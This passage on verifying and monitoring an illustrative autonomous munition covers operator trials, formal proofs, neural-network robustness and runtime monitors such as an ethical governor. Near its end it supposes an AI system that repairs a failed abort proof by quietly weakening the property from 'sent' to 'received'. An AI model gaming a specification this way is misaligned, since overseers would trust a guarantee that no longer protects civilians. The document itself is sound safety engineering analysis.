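The last column assumes a false-target rate of 1 per cent. Based on this report, a reviewer might approve Version 3 for one munition per operator and shifts of a few hours. The decision times help explain the results, since nobody can properly examine a vehicle and its surroundings in four seconds. The report should also give the share of genuine targets approved and the variation between operators, because a group that catches 80 per cent of false targets on average could include one person who catches half.

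Even 100 planted errors leave considerable uncertainty. If operators catch 80 of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the catch rate is about 71 to 87 per cent, so the rate of wrong approvals could be from 0.13 to 0.29 per cent. The true range is wider if a few operators supply most of the data.

The army should repeat the trial whenever it changes the screen, the operator's duties, the number of munitions per operator or the recognition model. For example, the standby arrangement for Patriot's launchers was meant to add a human check, but it also changed the effect of an ordinary order. A trial might have revealed this before anyone died. Repeating the trial with the same crews after some months in service would show whether trust had made them less careful.

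### Certifying the weapon instead

If people supervise machines so badly, an army might do better to prove that the machine works than to rely on supervision. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues for this in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019). She considers the phrase "meaningful human control", which many campaigners favour, too vague to be useful and proposes "meaningful human certification" instead.

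In her examples, people were in control and made mistakes. In 1994, two American fighter pilots mistook US Army helicopters over Iraq for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people aboard. In 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because intelligence staff had supplied the wrong coordinates for a warehouse, and the review process missed the error. She argues that giving the pilot a last chance to call off an attack would not necessarily help, because stress and time pressure make good decisions unlikely.

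Cummings proposes two layers of certification. First, senior people decide before the attack whether, and under what conditions, a target is legitimate. Second, engineers show through rigorous tests that the weapon can identify and attack that target better than people could in similar circumstances. She thinks Tomahawk cruise missiles already meet this standard against fixed, well-mapped targets. She also wants to end American weapons manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

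Cummings's argument would not have justified approving Version 4. In 2019 she judged computer vision far too unreliable for attacks on moving targets in unfamiliar conditions, and thought people had to keep control of those attacks for the time being. The more recent results for dusk, fog and new locations suggest this remains a serious problem. But she thinks armies would be obliged to use machines if they became better than people at such tasks.

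The proposal does not specify which human performance the weapon has to beat. Suppose an operator working alone, as in Version 1, mistakes 0.5 per cent of civilian vehicles for targets, and an improved Version 4 mistakes 0.4 per cent. Version 4 would beat the lone operator, but if Version 3 used the same software with operators who caught 80 per cent of its errors, it would wrongly approve only 0.08 per cent. People and software tend to make different mistakes, so together they can outperform either alone. A fair test would compare Version 4 with the best supervised alternative available for the same mission. Under heavy jamming, that might be Version 1 or not attacking at all.

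Article 36 would object however low the error rate was. It argues that the law of war is addressed to people, and that letting machines select targets would gradually stretch terms such as "attack" until people no longer made the decisions the law requires of them. It therefore wants a new treaty obligation to keep meaningful human control over individual attacks, enforced partly through weapons reviews. Other supporters of human control emphasise responsibility. If a certified weapon attacks a bus because of an unforeseeable error, the commander, the engineers and the certifying officials may each have a plausible defence, and a court may be unable to convict anyone.

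Cummings can reply that responsibility is clearest when a named official approves the target and the conditions in advance. That works well for a warehouse at known coordinates, but less well for Version 4, where the official approves a class of vehicle and the software chooses which one to strike. Her case is strongest where supervision is only nominal. Where trials show that operators catch four errors in five, removing the operators would require either much better software or a reason why the army can't keep them.

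## Proving properties of the decision software

Some of Version 4's rules, such as never attacking outside the approved area, allow no failures, so test flights alone cannot show that the munition meets them. A violation might occur only if the link dropped, the clock reset and an abort command arrived in the same second. Formal verification can cover all such combinations by proving mathematically that a model of a system, or its code, has a stated property. It works well for the software that decides whether to attack, but much less well for the software that recognises vehicles. The munition's figures below are illustrative.

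### A model, a property and a search

Engineers start with a model, a precise description of the states a system can be in and the steps between them. They write the property in formal logic, then run a procedure that either proves it or returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps that violates it. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes two main approaches. Deductive verification derives the property from a logical description of the system, much as geometers derive theorems from axioms. In model checking, a program searches every run the model allows.

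Version 3's state transition matrix is already a small model in which the property "the munition attacks only after an operator's approval" holds. Version 4 adds a single transition from searching to attacking. A model checker will return that transition as a counterexample within seconds, even if the engineers described the update as minor. An army could use such checks to help decide which updates to send to a lawyer.

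A model with 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion possible states, and each further fact doubles the number. Engineers therefore simplify the model. They might replace the munition's exact position with a single fact, "far enough inside the boundary". The proof then assumes the earlier calculation that "far enough" means 260 metres, and someone has to check that calculation separately.

The code may also differ from the model because of a programming mistake. One remedy is to check the program itself, for example with Java PathFinder, which analyses all possible paths through a Java program.

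### One rule in temporal logic

Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. **G** means "at every moment of every run" and **F** means "at some later moment, or now". Version 4's main rule can be written as

**G** (*attack* → (*class* ∧ *area* ∧ *time* ∧ ¬*aborted*))

The arrow means "only if", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". *Attack* is true at the moment the munition strikes with its warhead armed. *Class*, *area* and *time* are true if the commander has approved the target's class, the place and the moment, respectively. *Aborted* becomes true when an abort message arrives and stays true until the operator gives a new order. The formula means that the munition never strikes with its warhead armed unless the class, area and time are approved and it has received no abort since the operator's last order.

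A munition that never launched would also satisfy this rule, so engineers need other properties that require something to happen. One is **G** (*aborted* → **F** *disarmed*), which requires that every abort eventually lead to a disarmed warhead. But "eventually" sets no deadline, so a warhead that disarmed an hour after impact would comply. Engineers would need a temporal logic with clocks to require disarming within, say, one second.

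The proposition *class* needs the most caution because the decision software receives only the label that the recognition model gave the vehicle. A proof of the rule would establish that the munition never attacks a vehicle labelled as a bus, but it could still attack a bus that the model had labelled as a tank.

### The abort that never arrived

The change from Version 1 to Version 2 is simple enough to model-check by hand. Seven states are enough for the model if a working link delivers an abort instantly, a lost link stays lost, and the munition obeys every abort it receives.

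| State | What can follow in Version 1 | What can follow in Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Circling, link working | 2, if the operator orders an attack | 2, if the operator orders an attack |
| 2. Attacking, link working, no abort sent | 5, if the operator aborts or the link drops; 6, on impact | 5, if the operator aborts; 3, if the link drops; 6, on impact |
| 3. Attacking, link lost, no abort sent | Cannot occur | 4, if the operator sends an abort; 6, on impact |
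| 4. Attacking, link lost, abort sent | Cannot occur | 7, on impact |
| 5. Attack over, nothing hit | Nothing | Nothing |
| 6. Vehicle hit, no abort sent | Nothing | Nothing |
| 7. Vehicle hit, abort sent but not received | Cannot occur | Nothing |

Version 1 satisfies both the property "no attack follows an abort that was received" and the property "no attack follows an abort that was sent". It can reach only states 1, 2, 5 and 6, and it hits a vehicle only in state 6, where the operator has sent no abort.

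Version 2 can reach all seven states. An abort that the munition receives still leads to state 5, and no state follows state 5, so the property about received aborts remains true. The property about sent aborts is now false, and the counterexample is the path 1, 2, 3, 4, 7. On this path, the operator orders an attack, the link drops, a bus pulls up beside the target, the operator presses the abort button, and the munition hits the vehicle.

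The two properties are equivalent in Version 1, so nobody would have had much reason to care which one the engineers wrote down. If they chose the one about received aborts, the programme office could truthfully tell reviewers of Version 2 that the abort proof still held. But a proof can remain valid after an upgrade and no longer serve its legal purpose. The law requires attackers to call off an unlawful attack to protect the people near the target, and an abort message that is lost does not protect them.

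Lawyers should ask for proof of the property that the commander relies on, which here is that no attack follows once an abort is sent. When that property fails, they can decide what to accept in its place. One possible condition on Version 2 was that the munition abandon the attack if more than ten seconds remain when the link drops. With that condition, engineers can prove that no attack follows an abort sent more than ten seconds before impact. The dive takes 12 seconds, so writing out the property shows that the guarantee covers only aborts sent before the dive or in its first two seconds.

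### Programs with explicit reasons

Decision software can consist of thousands of nested conditions, which makes it hard to establish why it chose one action over another. A rational agent is a program that records its reasons. The most common design has beliefs (statements it currently stores as true), desires (goals) and intentions (the plans it has chosen). These terms don't imply that the program has a mind. Version 4 might store the beliefs "vehicle 7 is in the approved class" and "no abort has arrived", and form the intention to attack vehicle 7.

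*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends giving an autonomous system's main decisions to agents of this kind because engineers can verify the agents' choices. A tool called AJPF, an extension of Java PathFinder, checks the agent's actual program against properties that may refer to its beliefs. One such property, given in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), is that an agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location. The checking is done before the agent goes into operation, so it doesn't slow the agent down. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) says that the framework behind AJPF can handle a wide range of agent languages, provided each has a Java-based interpreter.

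Explicit beliefs help separate two kinds of failure in a weapon. If Version 4 hits a bus, investigators could find out whether the program believed the bus was a tank, which points to a fault in the recognition model, or attacked despite believing it was a bus, which points to a fault in the decision rules. A proof can rule out the second kind of failure in advance.

The computer scientists Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues applied the method to ethical choices in 2016. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) summarises their system, ETHAN, which was designed for exceptional situations. For ordinary situations, the researchers assumed that earlier testing or verification had made the system's behaviour ethical. When something unusual happened, a planner proposed several courses of action and labelled each with the ethical principles it would affect.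 The agent then ranked them using an ethical policy written for that context. Model checking verified that the agent followed the policy, choosing a plan that violated a principle only when every other available plan ranked worse.

*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024), a later paper on how to state such properties, includes an uncrewed aircraft among its examples. Version 4 could face a comparable problem when its fuel runs out with an explosive charge on board. Suppose its policy ranks danger to people as worst, damage to property next, and loss of the munition to the enemy as least bad. The planner's options are a road, a barn and an open field near enemy positions. A verified agent will choose the field. If there are people in the field and the planner has failed to label the danger, the agent will still choose it, and the proof will still be correct.

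Checking the agent is manageable because it works with short labels instead of images. With four plans and five principles, each of which a plan either violates or doesn't, there are 2<sup>20</sup> (about a million) possible sets of labels, and a computer can check them all. The number of possible colour images of only 52 by 52 pixels has about 19,500 digits.

The policy remains a human choice, like the requirements that lawyers derive from the law. Model checking can show that an agent follows a ranking that puts a barn above a munition, but not that the ranking is right.

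### Certifying software in layers

Fisher and other researchers have also proposed a framework for certifying autonomous systems, mainly for civilian uses, where existing standards offer little guidance on autonomy. The framework divides a system into three layers. The reactions layer handles low-level control, the rules layer follows explicit rules, and the principles layer handles unusual situations in which the rules conflict or no rule applies. For instance, a self-driving car might have to cross briefly into the wrong lane to avoid a crash.

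The layers need different evidence, as an application to Version 4 shows.

| Layer | Task in Version 4 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Steer the dive; keep the camera on a vehicle; recognise it | Trials, simulation, proofs about small control programs |
| Rules | Attack only an approved class, in the approved area and time, with no abort | Model checking |
| Principles | Choose where to come down when the fuel runs out | Model checking of the agent, plus lawyers' review of its policy |

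This division prevents strong evidence about one layer from substituting for missing evidence about another. A programme office that says it has "formally verified" Version 4 may have verified only the layer in the middle row.

The principles layer needs more caution in a weapon than in a car. Breaking a traffic rule can save a life, but software that could override the limits on attacks would defeat their purpose. Version 4's principles layer should therefore be able to cancel an attack that the rules allow, but never to permit one that they forbid. Engineers can also prove this by checking the main temporal rule against every possible output of the principles layer.

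### What robustness around an image means

Recognition models are neural networks, which calculate a label from an image through millions of numerical weights. They contain no explicit rule such as "a bus has a row of windows" for a model checker to examine. Researchers usually prove a more limited property called local robustness. For an image *x*, it requires that

label(*x*′) = label(*x*) for every image *x*′ with |*x*′<sub>*i*</sub> − *x*<sub>*i*</sub>| ≤ ε for each pixel value *i*

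Changing every pixel value by up to ε leaves the label the same. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, and ε is often only 1 or 2 on that scale.

A tiny network shows how the proof works. Suppose it has two inputs, calculates *h* = max(0, *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>), and labels a vehicle civilian if *h* − 0.2 is positive. For the image *x*<sub>1</sub> = 0.8 and *x*<sub>2</sub> = 0.3, *h* − 0.2 is 0.3, so the label is civilian. If each input can change by up to 0.1, *x*<sub>1</sub> is at least 0.7 and *x*<sub>2</sub> is at most 0.4. Then *h* is at least 0.3 and *h* − 0.2 is at least 0.1, which proves that the label can't change. If each input can change by up to 0.2, the inputs 0.6 and 0.5 are a counterexample, because *h* − 0.2 is then −0.1 and the vehicle is no longer labeled civilian.

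The best tools carry such bounds through every layer of a large network. The bounds loosen at each layer, so a negative lower bound may not correspond to any real image. The tool then splits the problem into smaller ranges and tries again, while also searching for real counterexamples. This can take hours or fail.

### What current tools can handle

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools performed on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them within the time limits, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Its results varied widely between types of problem.

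| Problem | Network | Proved | Refuted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to aircraft on avoiding collisions | 300 neurons, 5 inputs | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Indoor objects seen by a camera that moves slightly | Up to 7.4 million weights | 93 | 6 | 100 |
| Photographs with altered pixels | 138 million weights | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Object detection in 52-by-52-pixel images | Simplified YOLO detector | 66 | 0 | 72 |
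| Traffic signs with altered pixels | Up to 1.8 million weights, mostly limited to +1 or −1 | 0 | 36 | 45 |

The results for the aircraft networks are encouraging for decision and control software. These networks have only five inputs, so the tools can prove properties over whole ranges of flight conditions, rather than only around single images as with image networks. If Version 4 used a small network to steer its dive, engineers could reasonably hope to prove limits on the network's outputs at every permitted speed and angle.

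Tools have proved properties of a network with 138 million weights, so size alone is no longer a barrier. But many of the proofs for images cover only tiny changes. In the indoor problems, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, while a diving munition covers many metres between images. The traffic-sign problems involved larger changes, of up to 15 brightness steps, and no tool proved a single case. Two of the three traffic-sign networks had recognised more than 95 per cent of ordinary German test signs, so high accuracy is a poor guide to robustness.

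Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but training for robustness to larger changes reduces accuracy. One network design was tested on sorting small photographs into ten categories. When trained to withstand changes of two brightness steps, it labelled 84 per cent of images correctly, and the correct label was provably stable for 66 per cent of all images. When trained to withstand changes of eight steps, it labelled 57 per cent correctly, and the correct label was provably stable for 35 per cent. An army would be unlikely to field a recognition model that mislabelled about four images in ten, even if it came with such proofs.

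The tools also make mistakes. The fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. On a set of 200 image problems, one tool reported proofs for all 200, while the winner reported 123. The first tool had given ten faulty answers on other problems, but the organisers had to accept all 200 proofs because nobody had produced a counterexample. A sensible minimum for a weapon would be proofs that a separate program can check, which the organisers hope eventually to require from all tools.

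Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) found in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that some counterexamples worked on one computer but not on another because of rounding. A laboratory proof about the recognition model may therefore not hold on the munition's own computer, especially if engineers compressed the model to make it fit.

### Why a robust label can be wrong

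A local robustness proof shows that a network gives the same label to an image and to nearly identical images, but not that the label is correct. If Version 4 mistakes a bus in one image for a troop carrier, a proof around that image would show that it makes the same mistake on every slightly altered copy. Testers can avoid this by choosing images that the software labels correctly, but each proof still covers only images nearly identical to the one tested. A bus at dusk, or from another angle, differs from the nearest test image by far more than two brightness steps per pixel.

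A more useful property would be that the software never labels a bus as a tank. To prove it, engineers would need a mathematical definition of every image that shows a bus, including buses in dust, under nets and half hidden by walls. If anyone could write that definition, the army could use it to recognise buses and wouldn't need the neural network.

A partial solution is to use a second network to describe realistic changes. One set of competition problems does this with a network that generates slanted versions of handwritten digits. The winner solved all 72 problems and proved 64 of them. Engineers could try the same with dust or low sun. The proof would cover only the dust that the second network can generate, so testers would have to compare its images with images of real dust, as they would for any simulator.

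Correctly identifying a vehicle does not establish that attacking it is lawful, because lawfulness also depends on surrender and proportionality. Robustness proofs are best treated as evidence about one weakness of the recognition model, its sensitivity to small disturbances. Trials remain the main evidence on how often the model mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones.

### Keeping proofs after an upgrade

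Engineers would soon stop proving properties of the software if every update meant proving everything again. Assume-guarantee reasoning lets them keep the proofs for parts that have not changed. For each part, they prove a guarantee that holds if certain assumptions about the other parts are true. If the navigation system guarantees *A*, and the decision software guarantees *P* whenever *A* holds, then together they guarantee *P*.

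For Version 4, *A* could be "the estimated position is never wrong by more than 50 metres", and *P* could be "no attack endangers anyone outside the approved area". The proof of *P* also relies on the other figures behind the 260-metre margin, which are the vehicle's top speed, the length of the dive and the reach of the warhead. It does not rely on the recognition model being right, so engineers can retrain that model without redoing the proof.

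The table shows how some changes would affect two proofs.

| Change | Proof about the area | Proof about received aborts |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained recognition model with the same size, speed and form of output | Stands | Stands |
| Larger recognition model on the same computer | Recheck the timing | Recheck the timing |
| New satellite receiver with errors of up to 80 metres | Fails | Stands |
| New transition from searching to attacking | Redo | Redo |

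With the new receiver, the munition would need a margin of 290 metres. If the margin stayed at 260 metres, fragments could endanger people up to 30 metres outside the boundary. The effect of the larger recognition model is easier to overlook. The model might take up so much processing time that the software checks for aborts every two seconds instead of ten times a second, even though the abort code has not changed.

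Assumptions can also become false without any change to the weapon. If a new road lets enemy vehicles reach 20 metres per second instead of the assumed 15, they can travel 240 metres during the dive, and the margin has to grow to 320 metres. A separate monitor can check some assumptions in flight, but someone must be responsible for watching the rest. Engineers must also avoid circular arguments. Suppose the navigation system's guarantee assumes that the decision software will switch on a backup sensor, but the decision software does so only when it has a reliable position. The two proofs could then look valid because each relies on the other, even though the munition has lost its position.

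The legal team should receive the list of assumptions along with the proof, so that after an upgrade the team can check whether each assumption still holds. For the abort, the team must also check whether the guarantee still protects the people it was meant to protect.

### Proofs written by AI

For decades, people avoided formally verifying large programs mainly because the proofs took too much work. *PROMISE* (2026) gives the example of CertiKOS, a verified operating-system project with nearly 200,000 lines of proof for a kernel of fewer than 7,000 lines of code. At that ratio, 5,000 lines of decision software would need about 140,000 lines of proof, and people would have to repair some of the proof after each update.

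AI is quickly reducing the work these proofs require. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), researchers had Claude Code, an AI programming agent, prove that one stage of a compiler was correct. They gave it high-level guidance and reviewed the result but wrote none of the formal proof. In April, *PROMISE* still described AI methods as far from ready for large verification projects. In August, *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) listed 986,000 lines of formal economics that language models had generated. In November, *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) reported a ten-step method tested on more than thirty algorithms, with a proof checker confirming the results. AI can also build the verification tools. Over two months, Claude Code wrote the entry that placed second in the 2026 neural network competition.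 The entry solved 3,108 problems in the main track without a recorded wrong answer.

People don't have to trust the AI system that wrote a proof. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that proofs are hard to find but easy for a machine to check, so a language model can keep proposing proofs while a conventional program rejects the faulty ones.

Proofs about compilers and algorithms need few assumptions about the physical world, whereas a munition's control software also depends on sensors, timing and moving vehicles. AI could write the proof that Version 4 stays within its area, but establishing that the position error never exceeds 50 metres would still take measurements. Even so, making proofs easier to produce suits a weapon that changes in steps, since an AI system could try to repair the proofs overnight after each update.

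The risk then lies in the properties themselves. An AI system told to restore a failed abort proof might change "sent" to "received" in the property, and the checker would accept the new proof because it would be a valid proof of the weaker property. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* therefore urges special care before letting AI work on specifications as well as proofs. An army could keep the legal properties in a separate file that neither engineers nor AI systems can change without a lawyer's approval. The lawyer would need them in ordinary language, and *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* suggests translating temporal logic for readers without formal training. A lawyer who read "no attack follows an abort that the munition received" might well notice that the property doesn't cover aborts that were sent but not received.

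## Enforcing limits during operation

The proofs about Version 4's decision software depend on assumptions that may become false during a flight, such as a position error of at most 50 metres. No comparable proof exists for its recognition model. Engineers can still restrict the munition's behaviour by adding a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the system in operation and blocks or ends behaviour outside set limits. Monitors work well for limits that simple instruments can measure, but they add much less when they depend on the same camera as the software they check. The munition's figures below are illustrative.

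### A simple program in charge of a complex one

Runtime assurance, which combines a monitor with a safe fallback, began partly as a way to manage upgrades. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) described how engineers could introduce a new controller while a system was running, and demonstrated the method on a semiconductor manufacturing process. In a Simplex design, a simple, trusted controller protects the system from a more capable but less trusted one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the two controllers need not have the same abilities. A drone's main software might plan an efficient route through gusty wind, while its fallback only has to level the wings and turn back.

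The standards body ASTM adapted this approach for aircraft in a practice known as F3269. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain its parts, which would work as follows in Version 4:

1. The complex software proposes an action, such as attacking vehicle 7.
2. An input manager checks the data that the monitor will use, for example by comparing the satellite position with one calculated from motion sensors.
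3. The monitor compares the proposal and the munition's state with the limits.
4. A switch lets the proposal through if it is within the limits. Otherwise the switch blocks it and, if necessary, gives control to a recovery function, a simple program that keeps the munition in a safe state.

The monitor, switch and recovery function must be as trustworthy as the complex software would have to be without them. Designers must also show that, wherever the complex software is allowed to operate, a monitor can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function can handle it. For instance, if the munition has no room to turn back below 100 metres, the monitor must prevent flight below that height except in an approved dive.

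In *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (2023), a set of recommendations for NASA, Brat and Pai add that a monitor should be simpler than the system it watches and as independent of it as possible. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) offers runtime assurance as an alternative to assuring complex software at the design stage, but Brat and Pai hold that the software must still be assured even when it has a monitor. Their view is better for a weapon, because a monitor cannot limit mistakes it cannot detect.

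Flight testers often use several layers of protection. Thomas (2024) describes a drone flown by AI agents. One mechanism kept the agents' commands within bounds, and another disabled the agent if the drone exceeded its speed or altitude limits. The agent was also supposed to disable itself, and a remote pilot could disable it at any time. Self-disabling is the weakest of these layers because it depends on the software that has malfunctioned. Ancel (2024) describes NASA drone tests in which the runtime assurance system ran independently of the autopilot.

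### A monitor on a fighter jet

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a system called Guardrails on the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter. A human pilot flew the tests in September 2024 and deliberately tried to break the limits.

Guardrails continually predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, at that moment. From the prediction it calculates a safety margin, *h*, which is zero at the edge of the region from which the aircraft can still recover. The margin determines how much control the backup receives:

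λ = *e*<sup>−β*h*</sup>

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The constant β sets how quickly the backup takes over. λ is close to 0 far from a limit, where the pilot flies normally, and reaches 1 at the limit, where the backup has full control.

The system completed all 14 test points, which covered altitude, acceleration and a geofence (a virtual boundary on a map). It kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly through both limits. Acceleration briefly exceeded the 4 g limit by a fraction of a g because Guardrails used a simplified model of how the aircraft responds to commands. The aircraft also bobbed near the altitude limits as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. A stricter setting would have reduced the bobbing, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control.

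Blending could help steer Version 4, but it would not work for the warhead, because an attack cannot be partly carried out. The warhead needs a switch that stays open unless every condition for arming is met. The small overshoots are also a good reason to set a monitor's threshold inside the legal or approved limit.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin's ethical governor applies a similar design to the laws of war. It sits between the weapons and the software that proposes attacks, and it can withhold fire. Its inputs are the proposed action, the perception system's label for the target with a certainty score, outside intelligence, and a set of constraints. The governor keeps prohibitions from the laws of war in permanent storage, which nobody can change without two-key permission, and the mission's rules of engagement in temporary storage.

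The governor permits an attack only if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

- Has the perception system identified the target with enough certainty?
- Does the attack respect every prohibition?
- Do the rules of engagement require it?
- Is there a weapon and a release point for which the expected civilian harm is acceptable, given the target's military importance?

The governor lets the weapon fire only when the rules provide a positive reason to. Otherwise the weapon holds its fire, and the governor reports the constraint that blocked the attack. Requiring a positive reason is a sensible precaution because the weapon will not attack in a situation the rules fail to cover.

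Arkin's team demonstrated a prototype on a simulated drone whose main software proposed attacking every enemy target it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers were attending a funeral inside an approved attack zone. The governor withheld fire because the cemetery counted as protected cultural property. Another scenario, which Arkin and colleagues later reused to score autonomous weapons, placed a convoy near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. It allowed the strike because a table of hypothetical values permitted low collateral damage for a target of that importance.

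These scenarios show that the program can apply its constraints when it has correct labels, but not that it can obtain those labels in a war. The design assumes that accurate target recognition, with reliable measures of uncertainty, will eventually be possible. If the perception system labelled a wedding party as soldiers and assigned that label high certainty, the governor could approve the attack. The program also relies on whoever fills in the table of acceptable harm to judge proportionality.

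Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon would use the design. He said researchers hand in a project and "get little or no feedback".

### Comparing the system with its certificate

A certificate applies to a working system in particular surroundings, and both the system's condition and its surroundings can change in flight. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues propose that a system check whether it is still within the bounds of its certification. They call this self-certification, though the system does not issue itself a new certificate.

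The system keeps a "self model" of its components and how they should behave, and a "safety model" of the limits and assumptions behind its certificate. Monitors compare the two. For example, if a sensor that should report 20 times a second reports only ten times, the system can identify it as faulty. A sensor that reports on time but gives wrong readings is harder to detect. Once the system detects a fault, it can compensate, request help or, in the worst case, make an emergency landing. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) similarly suggests that a monitor trigger a "minimum risk maneuver" if conditions, such as extreme weather, go beyond those the certificate covers.

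Fisher and colleagues give the example of a drone that must report its status to its user every second. If antenna damage stops it from receiving but not from sending, the drone still meets the requirement and may be able to continue. Relying on this requirement alone would be dangerous in Version 4, because a munition that could send but not receive would keep reporting its status to an operator whose abort messages it could not receive. Its safety model therefore needs a separate requirement to receive, which the munition can check if the operator's station sends it a signal every second.

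Self-certification works best for the munition's own condition, such as its battery and sensors. It works less well for the surroundings because software often fails to flag unfamiliar images. Version 4 should stop attacking when any check fails.

### What a monitor can enforce on Version 4

| Limit | What the monitor uses | How reliably it can enforce the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Satellite navigation and motion sensors | Reliably, with a margin for position error |
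| Search time | Its own clock | Reliably |
| Number of attacks | Munitions launched since people last examined the results | Reliably, at the launcher |
| Target class | The recognition model's label, or a second sensor | Only as well as the sensors and models allow |
| Civilian presence | Camera images and earlier reconnaissance | Only for people and vehicles that these can reveal |

The launcher can enforce the limit of five attacks before people examine the results. Munitions that have lost their links can't share a running total, so they can't detect when the fifth attack has happened. But each munition can attack only once, so the limit holds even under jamming if the launcher releases no more than five until a person has confirmed the results.

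To enforce a limit on target class, engineers might use a second recognition model as the monitor. If each model mistook 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for targets and their errors were independent, both would be wrong about only 0.01 per cent. But if the second model repeated half of the first one's errors, the figure would be 0.5 per cent. Models that use the same camera and similar training images will probably share many errors. A laser that measured each vehicle's length would be a more independent check. If the approved tanks were 7 metres long, it could rule out a 12-metre bus, but not a bulldozer of similar length to the tanks.

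Civilian presence is even harder to verify. The monitor can enforce the cautious distance rule and the limit on the age of the reconnaissance, but neither rule establishes that the area is free of civilians.

### When the link is lost

Version 4, as described so far, keeps searching without a link until it reaches its preset limits. A safer default would be to treat the link as lost after two seconds without the operator's signal, then act according to what the munition is doing.

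If the weapon loses its link to the operator while searching, it should make its warhead safe, stop selecting targets and circle for two minutes in case the link returns. If it is diving and can still turn away, it should do so and then circle. In the last three seconds of the dive it can no longer turn away, and letting the attack continue is defensible because the operator could have aborted until moments before.

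If the link does not return, the munition should fly to a place that planners have checked is empty and come down there with its warhead safe. It needs a fuel reserve to do this. At 30 metres per second, it takes 100 seconds to reach a site 3 kilometres away, or 150 seconds against a headwind of 10 metres per second. If it also circles for two minutes, it must end its search with at least four and a half minutes of fuel left.

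Under this default, jamming would stop every attack. An army that wants Version 4 to attack without a link should obtain explicit approval, limited to places and times in which the facts are unlikely to change. In empty desert, the approval might last for five minutes after the link drops. The monitor can enforce this time limit, but only reconnaissance can establish that the desert is empty.

### How monitors fail

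A monitor is of little use if it shares a faulty sensor with the software it checks. Suppose an enemy transmits false satellite signals that place the munition 2 kilometres from its true position. If both components rely on those signals, both will wrongly calculate that the munition is inside the approved area, and the log will show no disagreement between them. To find the fault, analysts need a position from another source, such as the motion sensors or landmarks in the recorded video. Testers should transmit false signals on a range and compare the monitor's response with radar tracks of the munition.

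Late switching is easier to measure. The radius of a level turn is

*R* = *V*<sup>2</sup> / (*g* tan φ)

where *V* is the speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the angle of bank. At 30 metres per second and a bank of 45 degrees, the radius is about 92 metres. If the position could be wrong by 50 metres and the munition takes one second to detect the problem and start turning, the monitor must act at least 172 metres (50 + 30 + 92) before the boundary. This margin keeps the munition itself inside the area and is separate from the 260-metre margin for attacks.

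*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) aims to warn a pilot a quarter of a second before an aircraft becomes unsafe. The munition would fly only 7.5 metres in that time, so the warning would come far too late to keep it inside its area. Logs should record when the munition reached the trigger point, when the fallback took over and how close the munition then came to the boundary. If that distance shrinks from flight to flight, engineers can correct the threshold before a violation. Tests should include approaches to the boundary at full speed with a tailwind.

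A monitor can score well on some tests even if it raises alarms late. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluated robot monitors on a set of runs in which all 262 failed runs had reached the time limit, so a monitor could score well just by raising the alarm in long runs. Correcting for run length reduced one monitor's score from 0.979 to 0.637, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

A fallback can be dangerous. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German cargo drone concept that ends the flight if the aircraft crosses its geofence, to keep it away from populated areas. This is reasonable for a drone that flies over empty land, but a munition that ended its flight over a town could kill people there. Blowing it up in the air would scatter fragments, while landing it intact would leave explosives for someone to find. The log should record where each munition came down, so that the army can clear the site and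 check whether the site was empty. Brat and Pai recommend verifying that the fallback is safe from any viable state in which the monitor might trigger it. For Version 4, those states include low fuel, low height and a damaged wing.

False alarms lead to a slower kind of failure, because commanders who kept losing missions to them would press for looser limits. One monitor in *RESCUE* had a target false-alarm rate of 5 per cent but an actual rate of 26.5 per cent. Suppose that Version 4 would break a limit on 2 per cent of flights and that its monitor catches 95 per cent of those cases. About 28 per cent of alarms would be justified at the target rate, but only about 7 per cent at the actual rate.

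The army should log every change to a threshold, along with who approved it and why. Engineers can also replay recorded flights with the proposed threshold to show the commander its effects, for example that it would have removed 40 false alarms but missed two real violations. Fixing the cause of the false alarms, such as a noisy sensor, is often better than changing the threshold.

### Keeping the monitor while the weapon changes

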